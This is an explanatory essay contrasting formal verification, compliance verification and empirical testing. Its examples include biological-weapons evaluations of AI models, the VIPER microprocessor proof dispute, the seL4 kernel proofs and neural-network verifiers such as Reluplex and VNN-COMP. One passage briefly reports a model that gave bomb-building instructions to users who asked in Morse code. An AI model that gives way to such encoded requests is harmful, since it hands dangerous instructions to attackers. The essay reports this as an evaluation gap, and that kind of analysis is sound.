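# What "verification" means in formal methods, arms control and AI evaluation

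## Three uses of the word verification

People in AI governance use the word "verification" for three different activities, and the sentence "This model has been verified not to help build biological weapons" could report the result of any of them. A mathematician might take it to mean that someone has proved a theorem about the model, and an arms inspector might take it to mean that the developer kept a rule. At an AI company, it would most likely mean that staff ran some tests and the model passed. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to release a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available) or sign an agreement about one.

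Formal verification is mathematical proof that a mathematical description of a system satisfies a specification, which is a precise written statement of what the system must or must not do. Computer scientists, chip designers and some makers of safety-critical software use the word in this sense, for example when they prove that the core of an operating system meets its specification. In this sense, the biological-weapons sentence would mean that no input, even one nobody has tried, makes the AI model produce a forbidden output. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, describe formal verification as a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions. They add that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Part of the difficulty is that a proof needs a precise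 line between permitted and forbidden outputs. It is not clear that anyone can draw one here, because some laboratory protocols are useful for both harmless and harmful biology, and a user can split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent.

Compliance verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement or rule. Nuclear inspectors, regulators and auditors use the word this way, to describe a check on someone's conduct. Suppose a law required developers to remove certain virology papers from their training data, and an auditor found from a company's records that it had done so. The auditor could truthfully report compliance, but the model might still help someone make a weapon, because the law named the wrong papers or the model learned the same facts elsewhere. Song and colleagues use the word in this sense when they suggest that mechanisms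 built into computer chips could help in "verifying compliance", even with international agreements.

Empirical evaluation means running a system on chosen inputs and drawing conclusions from what it does. AI developers and outside testers do this before a model's release. For example, they might ask the model several hundred questions about pathogens and count the answers that would help an attacker. The results directly cover only those questions, asked in those ways, and any conclusion about other questions is an inference that can be badly wrong. Song and colleagues mention a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to users who asked in Morse code, a flaw that came to light only after its release. They concluded in 2025 that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. On this reading, a more accurate version of the sentence would be that the testers looked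 for help with biological weapons and did not find it.

### Verification and validation

Engineers also distinguish verification from validation, and much confusion about AI comes from forgetting validation. LIMSWiki's *Software verification and validation* quotes the usual formula, which comes from the software engineer Barry Boehm. The question for verification is "Are we building the product right?" and the question for validation is "Are we building the right product?" Many later writers say "system" instead of "product". Boehm wrote about the pair in *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979) and again in *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984).

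Pezzè and Young (2008) define the term more exactly in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, a chapter of a software-testing textbook. Verification means comparing two descriptions, such as a detailed design and the program that implements it, to find inconsistencies. Validation means comparing a description, or the running system, with what people actually need. A good specification is precise enough that nobody can dispute whether a given behaviour is acceptable, but validation always involves human judgment because the people who write specifications make mistakes.

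A system can pass verification and still fail validation. As a crude example, suppose a developer's specification says the model must refuse any question that names a pathogen on an official list, and someone verifies beyond doubt that it does. A user who describes the organism without naming it would still get an answer. If the aim is to prevent biological attacks, the failure of validation is what matters, and further verification against the same list would not reveal it.

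Writers have never used the terms as consistently as Boehm's formula suggests. Collofello (1988), in *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation*, a teaching module from the Software Engineering Institute, warned that the terminology was "often confusing and conflicting". For Collofello, validation takes place at the end of development and includes checking that the software complies with its requirements, which Boehm calls verification. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College reserve "verification" for formal techniques and note that other people use it for testing or even for validation. A committee reviewing the Space Shuttle's software found, in the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, that practitioners no longer tried to separate the two and treated "V&V" as a single activity. Kannan and Salado (2025), in *A Theory-driven Interpretation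 and Elaboration of Verification and Validation*, noted that some writers find Boehm's formula insufficient because one can verify or validate the requirements as well as the system.

### Definitions wide enough for proof, inspection and testing

The most widely cited definition of verification comes from the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the quality management vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Electropedia's *verification* (2024), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, repeats it: "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". ISO has since published a new edition, *Quality management* (2026), that changes some definitions, so this wording should be dated 2015.

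Almost any serious check fits the definition. The notes in Electropedia list inspection, alternative calculations and document review as sources of objective evidence, and allow "other forms of determination". Testing also fits, since the superseded entry, Electropedia's *verification* (2015), described verifying a design as applying "tests and appraisals". Neither entry mentions mathematical proof, but a proof is about as objective as evidence gets, so it is natural to count it among the other forms. The requirement can vary just as much, and might be a logical formula, an article of a treaty or a pass mark on an exam. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, from a reference work on systems engineering, gives both the ISO wording and a definition from project management that covers compliance with a regulation, which is close to the arms inspector's sense.

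Proof and testing can reasonably share a heading because, as Pezzè and Young point out, running a program on every possible input would itself be a proof, a "proof by cases". In their example, a program that only adds two 32-bit whole numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, which would take about 585 years to check at a billion pairs a second. Testers therefore check only a sample of inputs. Pezzè and Young call testing "optimistic" because it can pass a program that lacks the desired property. Many automated analyses make the opposite, pessimistic error and reject some programs that have the property. No method avoids both kinds of error for every program and every interesting property. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for all programs and inputs, whether a program will eventually stop. When an AI model is evaluated for biological weapons risk, an optimistic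 error means releasing a dangerous model, and a pessimistic one means holding back a safe one.

The ISO definition sets no minimum strength of evidence. A company that asked its model fifty questions and a company that proved a theorem could both claim to have followed it, provided each had chosen a requirement to match. Somebody must still specify the requirement, however, and the biological-weapons sentence leaves it unspecified. There is nothing definite to verify until someone states whether the model's help is being compared with that of a textbook, a search engine or an earlier model, and whether the person being helped is a novice or a trained virologist.

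Song and colleagues faced the same loose usage when they drew up a glossary for AI safety. The more than 100 participants from 11 countries at the April 2025 conference in Singapore had brought many incompatible definitions. The glossary keeps Boehm's contrast between validation and verification. Validation is ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, developer or society. Verification is "providing qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees that a system meets its specification". "Assurance" is the broader process of determining whether a system performs as intended, which requires specification, validation, design, implementation and verification together. Song and colleagues present these definitions as the usage of one document and do not claim that they are better than the alternatives.

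The phrase "justifications or guarantees" is broad. The document's verification heading includes attempts to break a model with hostile inputs, formal proof, and interpretability research, which tries to work out from a model's internals why it behaves as it does. Yet the three readings of the biological-weapons sentence fall in three different chapters. Proof is in the chapter on development, along with the rest of verification. Tests for dangerous biological knowledge are in the chapter on risk assessment, and compliance with agreements is in the chapter on control, which covers monitoring and intervention after a system exists. This is a defensible way to organise research, but a policymaker who looks up "verification" in the glossary will find a definition about systems and specifications, which does not obviously apply to a company or a government complying with an agreement.

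### The argument that open systems cannot be verified

A much stricter view of the word came from the earth sciences. In the *Science* article *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. They were worried because government agencies were relying on computer models of groundwater and rock chemistry to judge sites such as the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and modellers were describing those models as "verified" and "validated".

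Their argument starts from the Latin root, *verus*, meaning true. To verify something is to demonstrate its truth, which is possible only in a closed system, where every component is independently established and known to be correct. Logic and mathematics supply such systems, but an aquifer is not one, because geologists measure the properties of the rock at a limited number of points and have to estimate the rest. Their equations also average over detail too fine to represent, and even the measurements rest on assumptions about instruments and chemistry.

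Oreskes and colleagues argue that concluding the model is true because its prediction matches the observations commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Other models could have produced the same match, and two errors inside one model may cancel out. In their example, a person promises to stay home if it rains, but finding the person at home does not show that it is raining. A failed prediction does show that something is wrong, though it often does not show what.

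They also objected to a routine practice among some hydrologists, who divided their data in two, adjusted the model until it fitted one part, and "verified" it on the other. The second comparison usually went badly, so the modellers adjusted the model again. Oreskes and colleagues considered this simply further fitting to the data. The same problem arises when someone tunes a machine-learning system after seeing its test score. They also cite a review of five studies that checked earlier models against later events, in which none of the models had accurately predicted the future.

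They proposed "confirmation" as a replacement. Confirmation comes in degrees and grows with the number and variety of successful tests. They preferred to describe a model's performance with words such as "good", "fair" and "poor" because, they argued, "verify" and "validate" encourage the modeller to claim a positive result. They added in one sentence, without further argument, that the same was no doubt true of many "artificial intelligence models".

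Not everyone accepted this. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, described a literature in which some authors considered validation essential and others thought it impossible. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, used "verification" more narrowly, to mean checking the code and the numerical solution. They argued that people can do this with high confidence and that the main difficulty is validating the mathematical model against the world. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "verification" means. Oreskes and colleagues also allowed that the mathematical components of a model, or an algorithm inside a computer program, may be verifiable. Kannan and Salado take a middle position, in which verification makes a belief more justified but rarely certain.

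In one respect, the argument by Oreskes and colleagues applies less well to a frontier model. A groundwater model represents something else, whereas a language model is itself the thing under test, and its arithmetic is a closed mathematical object about which someone could in principle prove theorems. But whether it would "help build biological weapons" also depends on who is asking, what they already know, and what equipment and other tools they have, all of which is open in the sense they meant. Their point about failed predictions also applies. A single dangerous answer refutes the claim that the model never helps, while a long run of refusals only makes the claim more probable. If the sentence is read as reporting test results, "confirmed to some degree" would be the better phrase.

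### Claim, standard, evidence and trust

No definition will distinguish the uses, so it is more useful to ask what a given act of verification consists of. *System Verification*, an engineering handbook, describes verification as comparing an article of interest with a standard and concluding how well they match. That suggests three questions: what claim is someone checking, against what standard, and on what evidence? A fourth question, which is easy to forget, is what everyone else must take on trust.

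For the biological-weapons sentence, all of the answers differ between the three uses. A theorem covers all possible outputs, the standard is a formal specification, and the evidence is a proof. Outsiders still have to trust that the mathematical description matches the machine as it runs and that the specification captures the danger. An auditor's finding is about whether the developer followed a rule, and the evidence comes from records, interviews or site visits. Outsiders mainly have to trust that the developer has hidden nothing relevant. A test result is about the model's behaviour on a sample of inputs, and the standard is whatever score the testers chose as acceptable. Outsiders have to trust that the testers tried hard enough and that the model behaves in use as it did in the test.

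They must also trust the people who did the checking. The National Academies committee on the Space Shuttle divided independence into three parts: technical (the checkers did not build the software), managerial (they decide for themselves what to examine) and financial (someone outside the project controls their budget). A checker can have one kind without another. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the center's director and so was independent of the Shuttle program's managers, but the Shuttle program paid for part of its checking. The committee concluded that when one company both builds and checks the software, the checkers have no financial independence and only some technical and managerial independence. An AI company that tests its own model for biological risk is in the same position.

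## Proving a chip and an operating system kernel correct

A proof about a program usually begins with a precondition, which must be true before the code runs, and a postcondition, which should be true afterwards. For example, a one-line program might set y to x + 1, with the precondition that x is at least 0 and the postcondition that y is greater than 0. The standard way to prove this program correct is to work backwards from the postcondition. The line makes y equal to x + 1, so the postcondition will hold exactly when x + 1 is greater than 0. The precondition guarantees this, because if x is at least 0, then x + 1 is at least 1. The proof covers infinitely many values of x, which no tester could check.

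However, the proof is about the integers, and computers cannot store all of them. A common format gives a whole number 32 bits and allows values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. On a typical processor, adding 1 to the largest value gives the smallest. So when x is 2,147,483,647, the precondition holds, the program runs exactly as written, and y is negative. The proof's logic is correct, but it assumes a machine with unlimited integers.

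The remedy is to reason about a more realistic machine, whose numbers wrap round. The old proof then fails at the step from "x is at least 0" to "x + 1 is at least 1", and repairing it requires the precondition that x is below 2,147,483,647. Any code that uses the line must now come with a proof that x stays below that limit. In larger proofs, the postcondition of each step has to guarantee the precondition of the next, and a loop needs an invariant, which is a property that stays true however many times the loop repeats. The improved model still leaves out some possibilities, such as a faulty memory chip changing x.

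### The VIPER microprocessor

In the 1980s, three researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for systems whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls and nuclear power stations. One of them, Kershaw (1987), wrote in *The VIPER Microprocessor* that computer control could in principle prevent many accidents but was not yet reliable enough to take charge of human lives. The designers kept VIPER simple, with few instructions and no ordinary interrupts (signals that make a processor break off its current work), and made it stop if it detected an error in itself. They also intended from the start for the design to be proved correct.

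The sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes their plan in *Knowing Machines*. A direct proof that the circuit met its specification was impossible with the methods of the time, so they described VIPER at four levels, each more concrete than the last, and tried to connect them. Level A, the top-level specification, defines how each instruction should change the memory and registers. Level B breaks each instruction into a sequence of events. Level C, the "block model", is a diagram of the main components with a description of what each one computes. Level D describes the logic gates in enough detail to control the chip-making equipment.

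John Cullyer, who led the team, took three weeks to write a pencil-and-paper proof that level B implements level A. Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, then redid it with a proof assistant, a program that checks every inference against the rules of a formal logic. This took six person-months and more than a million inferences. *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* reports Cohn's result. The proof establishes less than one might expect, because levels A and B use the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so proving that they match did not require working out what that unit does. Cohn wrote in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that on this basis alone nobody could usefully call VIPER "verified".

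The block model does include the arithmetic, and proving it correct was much harder. Cohn first had to translate a mixture of formulas and diagrams into pure logic, with some guesswork about which lines connected to which. In an early version she swapped the names of two lines and derived plausible-looking results from the faulty description. She found the mistake only later, during an unsystematic inspection. She then derived how the block model processes each instruction, but did not finish proving that these results agree with level A. Cohn called the proof "partially completed" in *Correctness properties of the Viper block model* (1988), by which time it ran to about seven million inferences.

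There was no formal proof for the gates. Clive Pygott, the third designer, had compared levels C and D by simulation and case-by-case checking, a method the team called "intelligent exhaustion". NASA commissioned two specialists in Texas, Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, to assess the whole chain. According to MacKenzie, they objected that nobody had proved that the simulation covered every case, or that it relied on a correct translation between the two description languages. They accepted only the link between levels A and B as a formal proof and concluded that RSRE had "intensively simulated and informally checked" VIPER without formally verifying it. Their employer was developing its own proven microprocessor, so they had some interest in a harsh verdict. But Cullyer seems to have accepted the criticisms, since he repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margin of a draft.

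Even a complete chain would have left gaps at both ends. Level A does not cover what happens when an operator resets the machine or when the machine stops waiting for faulty memory, so no proof against level A could show that VIPER does either properly. Cohn also found minor errors in the descriptions at levels A and B. The finished chips did not appear to have these errors, which suggests that the descriptions used in the proof did not fully match the chips. The manufacturers seem to have worked from different documents, and they were already building chips when the Cambridge work began. Cohn's general point was that a proof connects two descriptions, and logic cannot detect whether one misstates what the designers intended or the other misdescribes the chip.

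The advertising omitted all of these qualifications. Charter Technologies, a small English company licensed to sell VIPER software tools, promised customers "a proof that the chip conforms to" its formal specification, and an RSRE form for a VIPER symposium used the same words. Another company's promotional article extended the claim to the gate-level design. Cohn said this extended claim could be called false. She warned that people who took such statements as assurance against design failure could cause a catastrophe.

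In July 1990 the magazine *Computer Weekly* reported that Teknis, an Australian company building a railway-crossing system with VIPER, was threatening legal action for misrepresentation. Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, passed the article on to a mailing list for users of Cohn's proof assistant. The ministry replied that it was all "a matter of interpretation of the words". But it was Charter that sued the ministry, in January 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested this, and Charter went into liquidation before a judge could hear the case.

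MacKenzie reports that nobody had found a bug in VIPER and that it had received an unprecedented amount of checking. The chip sold poorly partly because of the dispute over proof, but also because it was slow and many engineers preferred older processors whose bugs they already knew. The evidence for VIPER was probably better than the evidence for most of its competitors, though it was not the kind the advertisements described.

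Some engineers thought the critics were using too strict a definition. Martyn Thomas, who ran a software company, argued after the lawsuit that if only formal, machine-style derivations count as proof, most of mathematics is unproven. The ministry took the stricter view in its 1991 standard for safety-critical software. The standard defines a "Formal Proof" as one in which each formula follows from earlier ones or from axioms. It also describes a "Rigorous Argument", the kind found in scientific papers, and states that this is no substitute for a Formal Proof.

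### The seL4 kernel

The best-known complete proof of this kind is for seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted control of the hardware, so a fault there can undermine everything else on the computer. A microkernel is a kernel designed to be as small as possible. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code always behaves as its specification permits. They believed this was the first such proof for a general-purpose operating-system kernel.

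Like the VIPER team, Klein and colleagues used several levels of description. The abstract specification describes what each request to the kernel should achieve, but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. A translator generated it from a prototype in Haskell, a programming language that is relatively easy to reason about. Programmers then wrote the final kernel by hand in C, for speed. Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one, meaning that it can do only what the abstract one allows. They also proved that the C code refines the executable specification, and therefore the abstract one.

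Each of the two proofs works by matching steps. The verifiers define a relation between the states of the concrete system and the states of the abstract one. For example, the abstract state might contain a set of programs waiting to run, while the C code keeps them in a linked list, and the relation would hold only if the set and the list had the same members. The verifiers then show that whenever two states are related and the concrete system takes a step, the abstract system can take a corresponding step so that the new states are also related. If the systems start in related states, their states therefore stay related after every step.

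Most of the work went into invariants. The verifiers proved more than 150 of them, such as that two objects never overlap in memory, which meant showing that every kernel operation preserves each one. They also gave the C code a mathematical meaning by building a model of the language that includes the machine's word size and how data is laid out in memory. The one-line program at the start of this section would fail in that model without the missing precondition.

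The proof covers every possible behaviour of the programs running on the kernel, including malicious ones. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never enters an infinite loop, and cannot be subverted by a malformed request, which no test could establish. The verified kernel was small, however, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor). The proof took about 200,000 lines, including libraries and generated parts.

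Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools that later projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel of this sort would need about 6 person-years of proof. Student projects and an adaptation to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the main verification work began, and that work exposed another 144. Many were simple mistakes such as typing errors, but a good number could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

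Klein and colleagues themselves raised the objection that such a proof only shows that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification, and they agreed that this was true. They answered that people are more likely to notice mistakes in the specification, because it uses simpler concepts and is about a third of the size of the code when both are written in the same notation.

The seL4 project has since proved that the specification enforces integrity (no program can change data without permission) and confidentiality (no program can learn data without permission). A reader who cares about security can now check those two definitions instead of the whole specification. The project still cautions that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

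Proofs now also cover some of the steps between the C code and a running system. In 2009, users had to trust the compiler, the program that turns C into the binary instructions that a processor runs. Heiser (2026) explains that on some processors a separate set of tools now proves that the compiled binary has the meaning that the C proof assumed, so a compiler bug would make the check fail. The project's developers acknowledge that two of these tools provide less assurance than the proof assistant used for the main proof. For some configurations, there is also a proof that the program that sets up a system on top of the kernel does so as its description requires.

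Each family of processors needs its own proofs. For 64-bit Arm chips, Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 proofs, finished proving functional correctness in April 2024, integrity in April 2025 and confidentiality in August 2026. In June 2026 it also verified a RISC-V version of the kernel with extra features for real-time systems. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists which proofs apply to which hardware and settings. Some options, including running the kernel on several processor cores at once, have had no such proof, so the statement "seL4 is verified" is incomplete without the configuration.

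The project also publishes a list of assumptions, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is unusually frank about them. The main ones are:

- The assembly code is correct. On Arm this is now about 340 lines, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, within its operating conditions and without tampering.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address-translation buffer properly. These are fast stores of recently used data and addresses, and a stale entry could give a wrong result.
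- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, has put the kernel into a sound initial state.
- No other device overwrites the kernel's memory. Disk and network controllers can often write to memory directly, so someone must verify the software that drives them or leave them out.

Two further items are less clear-cut. The proof partly relies on a human argument about how the kernel's own memory accesses behave, and the project admits that "you have to trust us" to have listed all the necessary conditions. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information could leak, but the project says the model does not. For example, it leaves out attackers who learn a secret by timing an operation, much as the first proof about x and y left out the largest 32-bit integer.

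### Objections to program proof

The best-known attack on program verification came thirty years before the seL4 proof. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that program proofs would never play the role in computing that proofs play in mathematics. In their account, mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, which tends to expose mistakes. A written derivation is not enough on its own. They argued that nobody does this for the verification of a program because it is too long and dull to read, so people must either take it on faith or not accept it.

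They also objected on practical grounds that real programs change constantly, that a small change can require a large change to the proof, and that many useful programs have specifications so complicated that a proof against them would be hard to justify.

The article drew fierce reactions: MacKenzie quotes one critic who did not believe that a theorem's correctness is "to be decided by a general election", and the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who called it "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". But Dijkstra agreed that long formal proofs are unconvincing, and wanted short, elegant ones that a person could understand. The article still provoked some hostility forty years later. Lipton (2019), in *a polemical overreach*, recalled that someone had objected to reprinting it in a collection of classic papers on the grounds that it was a polemical overreach.

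Machine checking is the main reply to the argument about social processes. Nobody needs to read 200,000 lines of proof if a program can check each step. In proof assistants of the type used for both VIPER and seL4, people need to trust only a small core of code, because only that core can create theorems. A mistake anywhere else may stop a proof from going through but cannot make a false statement pass. People can concentrate on checking the core, and many projects depend on it, so it gets some of the scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues thought was missing.

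This reply is strong, but an episode in 2026 weakened it a little. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes a supposed refutation of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, that passed both the proof assistant Lean and an independent checker. The proof was wrong and relied on a soundness bug, a flaw that lets a checker accept a false statement. Paulson adds that such bugs have turned up in many proof assistants, including Isabelle, which the seL4 team uses, and that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught one that the original had let through.

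Mathematicians were always likely to recheck a result that startling. A false lemma in the middle of a long program proof would attract much less attention, which is close to what De Millo and colleagues feared. But people writing a proof in good faith are unlikely to hit such a bug by accident. Lean's developers have responded with four additional checkers, announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). One of them comes with its own proof of consistency, but Lean's official checker checked that proof, so some trust in the official checker is still necessary.

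The seL4 project's own figures give some support to the objection about change. Small local changes took little work to verify again, and one new system call needed less than a week of proof work. But a change to the way programs reply to messages, which affected less than 5% of the code, broke many invariants and took about a person-year to verify, or 17% of the original proof effort. The effort required may now be falling fast, because AI can write proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers 123 software libraries. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.5 million lines of proof about the messaging software Signal, which rest on 26,000 lines that people must still trust.

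The objection about specifications has held up best. A kernel's job is unusually well defined, yet the abstract specification of seL4 ran to 4,900 lines. For many other programs, the people who want them could not say precisely what would count as correct.

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection. He argued that talk of verifying programs is ambiguous, because "program" can mean either an algorithm or a process running on a computer. One can prove theorems about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and we can learn how it will behave only from experience. On this view, proof cannot guarantee the performance of a real machine even in theory. Oreskes and colleagues later drew a similar distinction between closed systems and natural ones.

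Practitioners mostly accept this. Cohn made the same point about chips, and the seL4 project states that people will always have to check some assumptions about the physical world by other means. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, for example, the theorem no longer applies. The disagreement is about how much this matters. Cohn guessed in the late 1980s that a proof at VIPER's level of abstraction made only a minor contribution to the reliability of a real system, compared with factors such as staff training and mechanical parts. She stressed that she was not an expert on reliability.

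Some evidence for seL4 now comes from its own developers, who report no functional-correctness defects in the verified code since 2009, through more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period they found small defects in every class of code that the proof leaves out, including the boot code and the code that depends on hardware assumptions, and others in configurations that nobody had verified. A mistake in the specification itself would not count as a functional-correctness defect, so the record does not rule such mistakes out, which is one reason the developers still test the verified code. But anyone who had read the list of assumptions would have known to look in the places where the defects were found.

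## Proving properties of neural networks

A neural network is odd to verify because its program is so simple. The program takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The whole program might take a hundred lines of code, and a team like the one behind seL4 could prove it correct. But that proof would show only that the computer multiplies and adds as it should. Whether the network can tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign depends on the weights, which no programmer wrote. A training procedure repeatedly adjusted them to reduce the network's errors on examples.

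The lack of a specification is a bigger problem. Kernel developers can write down what each request should achieve, but nobody can write a formula that is true of every photograph of a stop sign and false of everything else. (If someone could, there would be little need to train a network.) Researchers therefore prove narrower properties, most often local robustness. Let f(x) be the class, or label, that the network gives to an input x, which is a list of n numbers. The network is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if

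f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i from 1 to n.

For a photograph, this means that the label stays the same if someone changes any or all of the pixel values by up to ε. Testing cannot prove this because there are too many possible changes to try. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, has 3,072 values. If each value can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are 3^3072 versions of the picture, a number with 1,466 digits. A proof covers all of them, but the property is still modest. It concerns one photograph, it can hold even if the label is wrong, and slightly rotating the picture usually changes some pixel values by far more than ε.

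### Loose bounds and case splitting

Verifiers push a whole set of inputs through the network at once instead of trying them one at a time. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which records only the lowest and highest value that each quantity could have. For example, if y = relu(x) − relu(x) and x is between 0 and 1, y is always 0. But interval arithmetic gives each relu(x) a range of 0 to 1 and subtracts one range from the other, so the result ranges from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1. The range is too wide because the method doesn't record that the two terms are the same number, and so allows one to be 0 while the other is 1.

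The range from −1 to 1 is sound because it contains every value that y can take. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that if the enlarged set of outputs satisfies a property, the true network must satisfy it too. This range therefore proves that y never exceeds 2. It is too loose to prove that y never exceeds 0.5, although that is also true, so the verifier would have to answer "unknown".

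Splitting the input into pieces tightens the range. If x is between 0 and 0.5, interval arithmetic gives a range for y of −0.5 to 0.5, and the result is the same if x is between 0.5 and 1, so two pieces are just enough to prove that y never exceeds 0.5. With n equal pieces the range is −1/n to 1/n, so it takes 100 pieces to show that y is within 0.01 of 0. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting the ranges of five inputs into 100 pieces each makes 10 billion combinations, and cutting the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image in half makes 2^3072.

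A verifier that tracks formulas instead of only ranges needs to split the input range less often. Take y = relu(x) − relu(x). If x is between 0 and 1, the verifier can replace each relu(x) with x and find that y is exactly 0. This replacement fails if x can be anything from −1 to 1, because relu bends at 0. Many tools then bound relu between two straight lines. Over this range, relu(x) is never above (x + 1)/2 and never below ax for any slope a from 0 to 1. With a = 1/2, y is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2, which is 1/2, and by the same argument at least −1/2. Every other slope gives a looser bound, so the tool has to search for good slopes. Splitting the range once at 0 proves that y is exactly 0, because both terms are 0 when x is negative and both are x when x is positive.

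A relu network has a finite number of bends, so a tool that keeps splitting can in principle settle any question of this kind. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one verifier, PyRAT, as complete for relu networks in this sense, given enough time. Turing's theorem doesn't rule this out, because such a network always stops after a fixed number of steps. The difficulty is the number of cases, since 300 neurons can bend in up to 2^300 combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

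### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the best-known early success, tested a new verifier on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype used 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each network takes five inputs describing the situation of the two aircraft and produces five outputs scoring the possible turn advisories. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score.

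One of the ten properties to check requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property is more useful than local robustness because engineers chose its region of inputs to match a dangerous situation. They could state it because the inputs, unlike pixels, are physical quantities with known meanings.

Reluplex searches for a counterexample. It combines the network's equations with the negation of the property and looks for numbers that satisfy everything at once. All the conditions except the relus are linear, and the simplex algorithm, a standard method, handles those well. But each relu has two cases, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that working through all the combinations makes the search grow exponentially. Reluplex puts this off by temporarily letting a relu's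 output be inconsistent with its input, correcting the inconsistencies as it goes, and splitting a relu into its two cases only when necessary. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that many relus never need splitting. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, there is no counterexample and the property holds.

This allowed Katz and colleagues to handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete. It is easy to check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as a large family of search problems, and every known method takes exponential time on some of them. This is because a network can encode a logic puzzle. For example, a set of test problems called SAT ReLU turns a true-or-false formula into a network that can produce a certain output only if some assignment of the variables makes the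 formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle.

The ACAS Xu networks turned out to be easier to verify than the worst case, which is what NP-completeness describes. The original checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have now settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

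### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organisers run every verifier on rented computers of equal cost. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool can answer that the property holds, produce a counterexample or give up. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182, using straight-line bounds with adjustable slopes and then splitting into cases where the bounds were too loose. Its results varied a great deal between types of network:

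| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same label for all points in a region around a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about turn advisories | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Local robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |
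| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Local robustness, sometimes for a single pixel | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 was by far the largest network, and the winner settled every question about it, but there were only 18, and in some of them only one pixel could change. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of the questions about them remained open. Transformers, the design that language models also use, multiply computed values by one another, which is harder to bound than a relu. The proposers of the vision transformers had already simplified them to two or three layers, and the networks labelled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. But the proposers had also removed most of the images that were easy to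 attack or easy to prove, so the solved fraction would be higher on typical images.

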